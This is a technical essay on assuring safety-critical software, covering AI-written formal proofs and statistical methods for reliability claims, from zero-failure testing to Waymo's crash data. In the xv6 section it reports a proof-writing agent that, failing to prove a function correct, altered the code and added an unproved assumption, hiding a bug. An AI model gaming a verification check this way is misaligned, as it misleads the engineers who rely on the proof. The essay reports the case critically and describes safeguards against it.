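DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C, allows a manufacturer to use proof instead of some reviews and tests, including tests of whether code meets its detailed requirements. The manufacturer must justify every assumption and show that the method is *sound*, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that the result holds for the compiled program.

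Proof can also replace structural coverage, but only if the manufacturer shows that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code or data flows. Some testing on the real computer is still required, because a proof relies on a model of the hardware. A modified program also still needs change impact analysis, which must include identifying the proofs and assumptions that the change affects.

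### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, writing proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. AI systems have sharply reduced that work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents running Anthropic's Claude models to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The agents wrote most of the 1.6-million-line proof, and Rocq, an established proof checker, checked it. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers and the time of two experts.

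One of the resulting theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. This holds even if several processors are running at once and the power is cut at any moment. The theorem does not guarantee that the system prints anything. The project also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

The researchers also measured how long it took to repair the proofs after a change. Their proof is about the compiled program, so even a small edit can move instructions to new addresses and break proofs throughout the system. They switched to a new xv6 version 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time. The longest took 12.2 hours, after an edit that changed a specification as well as the addresses.

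This is much less effort than seL4's 25 person-years, although the two projects proved different things and seL4's figure includes the design of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts to guide the agents, and found them poor at inventing abstractions. When an agent could not prove one file-system function correct, it changed the code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed.

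Anthropic and the company Theorem have applied AI-written proofs to far more programs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They started from *fuzz harnesses*, short programs that developers already use to feed a library large amounts of random data. For each harness, Claude had to prove that the compiled program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The project covered 239 harnesses for 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

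### Errors that a proof can miss

These harnesses were convenient but narrow specifications. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small library that reads data in chunks. Its harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. A proof that this never crashes is valid, but it covers only one read. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40, only 24 remain, and the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that generate every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. These harnesses are harder to prove properties about because the sequences can be any length.

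A specification can also fail to cover the property it was meant to guarantee without anyone noticing. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that their theorem about surviving a crash assumed a fresh disk after every reboot, so it proved nothing about recovering files. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither of them had read in full. The best protection is a final theorem short enough for people to review. The final theorem about xv6's console depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, besides the processor model, so reviewers can ignore most of the 1.6 million lines. For a safety-critical system, they would also have to compare the theorem with the hazards, as they would when reviewing an ordinary requirement.

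Errors in the model of the hardware are harder to find by reading. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with their model. They found 35 discrepancies. The most serious was that the model's disk carried out requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them, so they corrected the model and repaired the affected proofs. Such tests can only sample the hardware's behaviour. Models also commonly assume that memory returns whatever the program last stored there, and a proof of the A320's L104 software that made this assumption would not have covered flipped bits. Engineers who anticipate flipped bits could instead include them in the model and prove that the software recovers from them.

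Even if source code is proved correct, a compiler error can still produce a faulty program. The xv6 and Anthropic projects avoided this by verifying the compiled program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. Recompiling the program can break such a proof, though the xv6 figures suggest that agents have made it practical to redo the proof.

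Proof checkers can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses a soundness bug in the checker Lean and recommends extra tests before anyone trusts AI-written Lean code. One precaution is to have the checker list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, which would expose an agent that had added one. Another is to repeat the proof in a second checker. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, the agent found that the Lean version of the processor model handled "and" and "or" incorrectly.

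Ordinary testing remains useful after a proof because it exercises the parts that the proof assumes are correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that feeding random data to a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran. *Keel* (2026) reports testing a verified checker for the Linux kernel on about 64 million altered inputs without a crash. The same campaign found five bugs in an existing checker tested alongside it.

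## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

Engineers estimate the probability that software will fail by running it on demands chosen at random from its operational profile, or by observing it in service, and counting the failures. Passing tests and checked proofs do not give this probability by themselves. Engineers hope to see no failures in safety-critical software, so they need to know how long it must run without failing to justify a particular claim.

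### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a reactor shutdown system has a pfd of exactly *p*. It handles any one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and if the demands are independent, it handles *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a worse pfd is even less likely to manage this. After *n* successes and no failures, engineers can therefore claim that the pfd is at most *p* with

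confidence = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For example, a system that fails on one demand in ten has a 4.7% chance of getting through 29 demands without a failure. After 29 successes, we can therefore claim with 95.3% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.1.

The rule for continuous operation follows from the same reasoning. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that repeats its calculation *K* times an hour and has the same small probability *p* of failing in each cycle. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very close to e^(−*Kpt*). Since *Kp* is the failure rate per hour, usually written λ, a failure-free run of *t* hours supports the claim "the rate is at most λ" with

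confidence = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

In both cases, 95% confidence takes about 3 divided by the target, and 99% takes about 4.6 divided by the target.

| Claim | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd at most 10⁻³ | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| pfd at most 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands |
| pfd at most 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 demands | 460,515 demands |
| Rate at most 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 461,000 hours (53 years) |
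| Rate at most 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| Rate at most 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3.0 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

If the system fails once during the test and nobody changes it, the engineers can continue, but they need about 66,000 demands instead of 46,000 to claim a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. Usually, though, the developers fix the fault, which changes the program. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating the changed program as new and counting only the demands since the last fix, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make it. If the system fails on demand 40,000 and is repaired, the count returns to zero. Strictly applied, this rule would also reset the count after every update, though there are ways to keep some of the credit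 for earlier demands.

### What the confidence means

A confidence of 99% means that a system with a pfd above the limit would have had at most a 1% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 99% chance that the pfd is below the limit.

Suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 systems for the 46,050-demand test. Ten have no faults, and the other 990 have a pfd just above 10⁻⁴. All ten fault-free systems pass, and so do about ten of the others. About half of the systems that pass are therefore worse than the claim, even though they all passed a test that gives "99% confidence". If most of the submitted systems had been fault-free, nearly all of those that passed would have been too.

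To say how likely a claim is to be true, an assessor needs some belief about the system before the test starts. Bayesian statistics combines that *prior* belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work through the case of an assessor who begins with no useful knowledge of the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this assessor should believe that the system will survive a further *t* hours with probability

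*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A thousand hours without failure therefore gives the system an even chance of surviving another thousand, and a 10% chance of surviving another nine thousand. To claim an even chance that the system will survive 10⁹ hours, an assessor would first have to observe it running for 10⁹ hours without failure.

A stronger prior belief in the software's reliability shortens the test, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants a 50% chance of 10⁶ hours without failure but will test for only 10³ hours. The assessor must already believe in roughly the 10⁶ figure before the test, which adds almost nothing to that belief.

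The zero-failure test can also reject systems that meet the claim. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴, the claimed limit, has only a 1% chance of passing the 46,050-demand test. Even a system with a pfd ten times lower has a 37% chance of failing. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs software much better than the claim requires.

### Why the highest claims are out of reach

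Butler and Finelli of NASA asked how anyone could confirm that software had a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion, but 10,000 copies would still take an average of 114 years, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

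They found that the testing time depends heavily on how often the software receives an input. If a program receives one input a month in service and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, the same target takes about 16 days. A reactor protection system is somewhat like this, because real demands are rare and testers can simulate them one after another. A flight-control program typically receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

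One proposed shortcut was the *reliability growth model*. Developers test a program, fix each fault they find and record how long the program runs between failures. They then fit a curve to these times and extrapolate it to estimate the current version's reliability. This lets them use the whole history of testing instead of just the period since the last fix.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their fitted curve reached the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last of those 23 faults would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. All six programs in the experiment gave similarly impractical results, even with the generous assumption that the curve stays accurate that far beyond the data.

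Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. Testing had gone on almost 12 times as long by then, but the mean time to failure had risen less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems, which Littlewood identifies as IBM's, where about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

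Another weakness of growth models, at any level of reliability, is that most of them assume every fix works or average the bad fixes into a general trend, so a good trend over 100 repairs does not show that the 101st was harmless.

Redundancy could make a low failure rate easier to demonstrate, but this depends on how often the redundant versions fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and a voter takes the majority answer. The system then fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If their failures are independent, this happens on about three inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, calculated from versions that are easy to test individually. If all three versions fail on exactly the same inputs, voting doesn't help and the rate is about 4 × 10⁻³ per hour.

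Experiments have found that separate versions do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known one, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, the next is more likely to get it wrong too. Redundant versions did improve reliability in the experiments, but nobody can tell how much they improve a new system without measuring how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing any other system to the same level. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and shared failures occur once in 10⁷. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failures, and engineers who took this as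 proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

A manufacturer might argue instead from the track record of its development methods. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with realistic numbers, this supports only a weak claim. If a method has met its target in all *n* past projects, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

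Formal proof could justify a much stronger prior belief. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought it might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The proofs of seL4 and xv6 make that judgement look out of date for small programs. It is still hard to turn a proof into a failure rate, though, because the specification or the hardware model could be wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

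Software with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour may still exist. Some systems have excellent records after long use, but it is difficult to know beforehand which systems will achieve them.

### The case for modest claims

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should still quantify software reliability where they can, because omitting it distorts decisions about the rest of the system. In Ashmore's example, an accident happens if software component A and mechanical component B both fail, or if a third component, C, fails. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers often enter an absurdly small failure probability for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to be the only risk worth reducing. But if the evidence justifies only 10⁻² for the software, A and B together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten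 times as much as C, and the engineers would have spent their money on the smaller risk.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid that mistake, and testing can often provide one. Showing a pfd of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million successful tests. Ashmore's equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including the time to check the answers, so that many tests would take about four hours on a single core. Some programs are small enough to test completely. A 32-core computer could run every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three on/off settings within a day. If the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, an exhaustive test doesn't depend on the operational profile.

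The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England is an example of a modest claim. According to Littlewood, its main software-based protection system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. The assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and code analysis, but the consensus was that it supported only 10⁻³. The pre-licensing tests were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, which also had a much simpler, hard-wired protection system, and found that 10⁻³ was enough. Testers later ran a statistical test of the software on the scale needed for 10⁻⁴.

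This conflicts less with Littlewood and Strigini's argument than it might seem to. In 2011 they objected that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, when they had meant only that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They accepted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, errors in the test equipment or the oracle become the main source of doubt. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle accepts wrong answers, running more tests with the same oracle will not remove it.

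### Miles without a fatal crash

Cars need far less reliability per hour than airliners, but the rule still requires very long tests. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied it to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was at least as safe, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Showing the same for reported injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, because injuries are much more common.

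Kalra and Paddock also considered cars that sometimes kill people. If a car's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called RAND's 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in under six months. Jones's arithmetic is right, but RAND was calculating how much evidence is needed before release, and a company can have 100,000 cars on the road only after releasing them.

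The largest published record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. This is almost exactly the RAND distance, but it does not establish RAND's claim, which requires that nobody died in those miles. Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. For more common outcomes, its figures are much better than those of human drivers in the same areas:

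| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to put down to chance. These are Waymo's own figures, but it publishes the data behind them, and Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) published an earlier comparison at 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed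 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These totals combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the statistics weaker, and that researchers have long pooled different versions, and even different manufacturers, in studies of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooled totals are reasonable evidence of whether the service as a whole has prevented injuries, but they are much weaker evidence about a newly installed version. At Waymo's average rate, a version that drove 16 million miles before being replaced would be expected to have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes. A version with five times that rate would still have a 41% chance of having none. Waymo approves each new version by testing it against a set of acceptance criteria and making a separate safety case, not by relying on the totals.

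### How long a regression can stay hidden

A company can use the same statistics to work out how quickly it would notice that an update had made things worse. Suppose the old version had one incident per million miles, and the company drives the new one for ten million. If the rate has not changed, the company should expect ten incidents, but it could easily see seven or 14 by chance. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, and an unchanged version has a 4.9% chance of 16 or more incidents. The company could therefore declare a regression at 16 incidents and keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

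If the new version is really twice as bad, the expected number is 20, and the chance of reaching 16 is 84%. This is the *power* of the test, the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. For smaller distances or smaller changes, the power is much lower:

| Miles driven by the new version | Incidents needed to declare a regression | Power if the rate rises by half | Power if the rate doubles |
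|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 7% | 14% |
| 5 million | 10 | 22% | 54% |
| 10 million | 16 | 43% | 84% |
| 20 million | 29 | 60% | 97% |

A company that sees 13 incidents in ten million miles has not shown that the update is safe. The test would miss a 50% increase in the incident rate more than half the time. The table is also slightly optimistic, because it assumes the company knows the old rate exactly. If the company checks the count every week and reacts to the first bad-looking result, its false alarm rate will exceed 5%.

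Rarer incidents require more miles. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injuries of any kind per million miles, a company would expect ten in about 15 million miles. At the human death rate in the RAND calculation, it would need about 920 million miles to have the same 84% chance of noticing a doubling. Waymo's driving up to June 2026, across all software versions, totals less than a third of that. If the death rate had doubled, about 20 people would have died by the end of the test, ten of them because of the regression.

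Companies can gather evidence sooner by counting minor crashes instead of serious ones. This works if minor and serious crashes rise together. An update that made a car slightly better at parking and slightly worse at noticing pedestrians at night could reduce total crashes while causing more deaths.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same. In the message that Jones was answering, Strigini accepted that this and similar assumptions are normally wrong, but defended the calculation as a check on overconfidence. If a company's record would not support its claim even under ideal conditions, it won't support that claim under real ones.

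The operational profile also changes. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. A perfect record in Phoenix would be weak evidence about Minneapolis in January. Littlewood notes that there is no accepted way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. The human benchmark also changes. A car that matched the average American driver in 1994, when there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, would have been much less safe than average by 2013.

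Trials are not independent when they resemble or affect each other. A flight-control program that runs ten times a second in smooth cruise receives almost the same input 36,000 times in an hour, so counting these as 36,000 separate demands would be misleading. When software remembers earlier inputs, restarting it for each test can also hide faults. The first version of the oil-pressure function, whose counter overflowed after 11 minutes of low pressure, would pass a million one-minute tests if testers restarted it each time. In a fleet, one snowstorm can expose the same fault in hundreds of cars in an afternoon, so the number of incidents varies more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

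The last assumption is that somebody notices and reports every failure. If an oracle detects only half of them, 46,000 apparently failure-free demands support a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴. Crashes on the road also go unreported, and Waymo cites a government estimate that police never receive reports of about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers. Waymo corrects for this when it compares injuries of any kind, but not when it compares serious injuries or airbag deployments, where missing reports would make human drivers look safer than they are. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other driverless fleets. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that US operators must report their crashes but not their mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily.

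## Using the old version's record as evidence for the new one

Suppose a reactor shutdown system has handled 46,000 demands without a failure, and its developers then correct one line of code. They could make the same reliability claim for the new version immediately if they counted the entire old record as evidence. If they discarded that record, the new version would first have to handle another 46,000 demands without a failure.

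Discarding the old version's record after a change is cautious, but it wastes useful evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability. Because this is rare, they consider the old record still relevant, though somewhat less so. Losing that evidence matters most for systems with very strict targets, which rarely have enough of it anyway. Discarding the record also gives developers a reason to leave a known fault in place, since fixing it would mean losing their evidence.

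Keeping the whole record assumes that the update did no harm, which is what the developers are supposed to show. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue that current practice is often either to keep the whole record or to discard it.

### Proven in use

Software is *proven in use* if its past service justifies trusting it in a new application or version. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508 accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, so the old version's record doesn't count for a changed version. But an annex to the standard gives formulas for deriving a reliability claim from failure-free operation, and many developers would like to use them without checking whether they apply. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood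 (2015) report hearing from assessors about developers who want to "put in the numbers" and read off a safety integrity level.

Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who wants to use an existing operating system for a function that must meet SIL 3. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, and the zero-failure formula requires only 46 million. But the formula assumes independent trials with inputs from the same distribution. An operating system retains state from startup to shutdown, so a single trial is an entire run, and its input is everything the system received during that run, including the timing. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice. They cannot see how the client could show that future runs will come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

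They mean "identical" strictly, because one unusual input can be enough to invalidate the record. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. Service records usually contain no examples of the mode, so a buyer may not know it exists. If that combination occurs occasionally in the buyer's application, the software will fail each time, despite an excellent record on almost the same inputs.

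The relevant condition may be an input that nobody has listed. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Its earlier record had depended on the GPS signal being available.

Some protection systems can meet Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions because they return to the same initial state after each demand. A car on public roads cannot meet them, if only because traffic changes from year to year. This is a good reason not to put its mileage directly into the formula, but the mileage still has some value as evidence.

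### Therac-25 and Ariane 5

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). Its manufacturer, AECL, had reused software from earlier machines, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 contained the same fault that investigators linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas, but it also had hardware interlocks, which are physical safeguards that limited the consequences of a software error. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks on the Therac-25. The company's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the two machines shared some routines until the fault was found in both.

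The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together. The software had been failing, but nobody counted the failures because the interlocks hid their consequences. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software is used, not of the software itself.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It had lost all guidance information because both of its inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's motion, failed together (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). Their software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the failure to a number related to horizontal speed, which the software tried to store in 16 bits. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane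 4, so the number no longer fitted. The backup unit ran the same program, so it failed in the same way.

Engineers could have found this fault by testing the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed it, because they would never have produced a value large enough to trigger it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who wants to give the old record partial weight can use it to help form a prior belief about the new version, then update that belief with test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Few assessors can justify that much detail, so they may choose a convenient distribution whose shape makes them more confident than the evidence warrants.

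Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proposed *conservative Bayesian inference* in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. An assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then takes the worst conclusion that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs could give.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ and knows nothing else about it. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% at 1, where the system fails on every demand. The expected pfd, which is also the probability of failure on the next demand, is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1.

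A single successful test rules out a system that always fails, so the worst prior has to change. It still consists of two points. More generally, if the assessor has confidence 1 − α that the pfd is at most *y*, the worst prior puts probability 1 − α at *y* and α at some larger value *z*. After *n* tests without a failure, the expected pfd is

[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − α) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿα] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − α) + (1 − *z*)ⁿα]

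and a computer finds the *z* that makes this as large as possible. It is a compromise. If *z* is too high, the system would almost certainly have failed a test, and if it is too low, it adds little to the expected pfd. After 1,000 tests in the example, *z* is about 0.0011. A system that bad would have had a 32% chance of passing all of them. The tests reduce the probability of this bad case from 10% to about 4%, and the worst-case expected pfd from 0.1 to 0.00014.

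### Confidence that the new version is no worse

Regulators already accept informal arguments that a new system is no worse than an old one. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can get simplified approval by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change not reduce safety. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) quantified this idea as *c*, the assessor's confidence that the new version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no greater than the old version's. A statement that gives a value for *c* is called a *no-worse-than claim*.

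In their simplest case, the assessor knows that the old pfd is exactly *p*A. With probability *c*, the new pfd is at most *p*A. With probability 1 − *c*, it is higher, and nothing in the claim limits how much higher, so the worst case is 1. The expected pfd of the new version is therefore at most

*c* × *p*A + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*A)*c*

If the old pfd is 10⁻⁴ and *c* is 0.9, the result is 0.10009. An assessor who knows that the old version fails once in 10,000 demands, and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, can therefore claim no better than about one failure in ten demands. Nearly all of the 0.10009 comes from the 10% doubt. If the old version were ten times as reliable, the result would still be about 0.1, whereas raising *c* to 0.99 would reduce it to about 0.01.

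Nobody expects a one-line correction to make a shutdown system fail on every demand. But the assessor has not stated any belief that rules this out, and a short test can do so instead. The two-point formula applies here as well, with *y* equal to the old pfd and α equal to 1 − *c*. For an old pfd of 10⁻⁴, it gives these worst-case expected values for the new version:

| Tests of the new version, all passed | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.99 |
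|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.0038 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.0029 | 0.00049 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00038 | 0.00014 | 0.00010 |
| 10,000 | 0.00013 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |

Ten tests reduce the 0.1 by a factor of 26. The tests have to be independent demands from the operational profile, as in the zero-failure method. Testing also makes the exact value of *c* less important. Without tests, an assessor with *c* = 0.5 gets a result 50 times as high as one with *c* = 0.99, but after 1,000 tests the result is less than four times as high.

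However many tests the new version passes, the result never falls below the old pfd of 10⁻⁴, because the worst case under "no worse" always includes a new version with the same pfd as the old one.

In practice, the assessor is also unsure about the old version. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd is at most 10⁻³ and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, these two doubts never overlap, so they add up to 11%, and the expected pfd before testing is 0.111. After 10,000 successful tests it falls to 0.001, but again it cannot fall further.

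The assessor can remove this limit by justifying a belief that the old version may have no faults. If there is a 50% chance that the old version is perfect, and a 90% chance that the new one is no worse, there is at least a 40% chance that both are perfect. Each successful test raises this probability. With this belief, 10,000 successful tests reduce the worst-case expected pfd in the same example to 0.000037. The belief is easier to justify for a small protection system than for a large program.

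### Why the old version's distribution is optimistic

Suppose the assessor has a complete probability distribution for the old version's pfd and is certain that the new version is no worse (*c* = 1). Littlewood and colleagues prove that using this distribution as the new version's prior is optimistic once testing begins, even though it gives the new version no credit for any improvement.

For example, suppose the old version is equally likely to have a pfd of 0 or 0.1. If the new version has the same prior and passes 100 tests, the assessor can practically rule out 0.1, since a system with that pfd would have only a 0.003% chance of passing. The expected pfd falls to about 0.000003. But suppose instead that the update improved a bad system from 0.1 to 0.01. Its remaining faults are harder for testers to find, so it has a 37% chance of passing. The tests then leave much more doubt, and the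 expected pfd is 0.0027, about 1,000 times higher.

The error is smaller with more realistic distributions. In one example, the old version has an expected pfd of about 0.001. After 100,000 successful tests of the new version, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.000026, whereas reusing the old distribution gives 0.000009.

### When a longer record makes things worse

Salako and colleagues extended the method to *confidence bounds*, claims such as "we are 95% confident that the rate is below the target". They also included the old version's failure-free operation directly, instead of summarising it as a known pfd. In their example, the target is at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The company is 90% confident that each version is 100 times better than this, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. Their formula gives the distance that the new version must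 drive without a fatal crash:

| Old version's miles without a fatal crash | Miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 million |
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 50 billion | 516 million |

An old version's record of 460 million miles reduces the new driving required by more than three-quarters, which could make an impractical test practical. But a very short record slightly increases the driving required, and an extremely long one increases it enormously.

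The increase at the bottom of the table comes from a strange worst case. If the old version had only met the company's goal of one fatal crash in 10 billion miles, it would probably have had about five in 50 billion. A record of none suggests that it was much better than the goal. The company's stated beliefs allow for the new version just missing the target in exactly this situation. As the record grows, this possibility takes up more of the remaining probability.

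Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief absurd, and they agree that experience would not normally support it. They advise assessors to look again at the evidence and state whatever further belief would rule it out. For example, the company might be able to argue that the update is equally likely to be harmless whether the old version was good or excellent. They also warn assessors against choosing a belief because it gives the best answer.

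### Bootstrapping from one period to the next

A company that cannot prove a very low accident rate before release might still justify operating for another month. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose making a series of such limited claims. Safe operation so far supports the claim that the probability of an accident will stay below a chosen limit for a further period, called the *confidence horizon*. If that period also passes safely, the longer record supports a longer horizon.

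The argument starts from a belief that the system may have no dangerous faults, and again takes the worst case for everything else. The table gives the prior probability of having no such faults that an assessor needs for 95% confidence in no accidents:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

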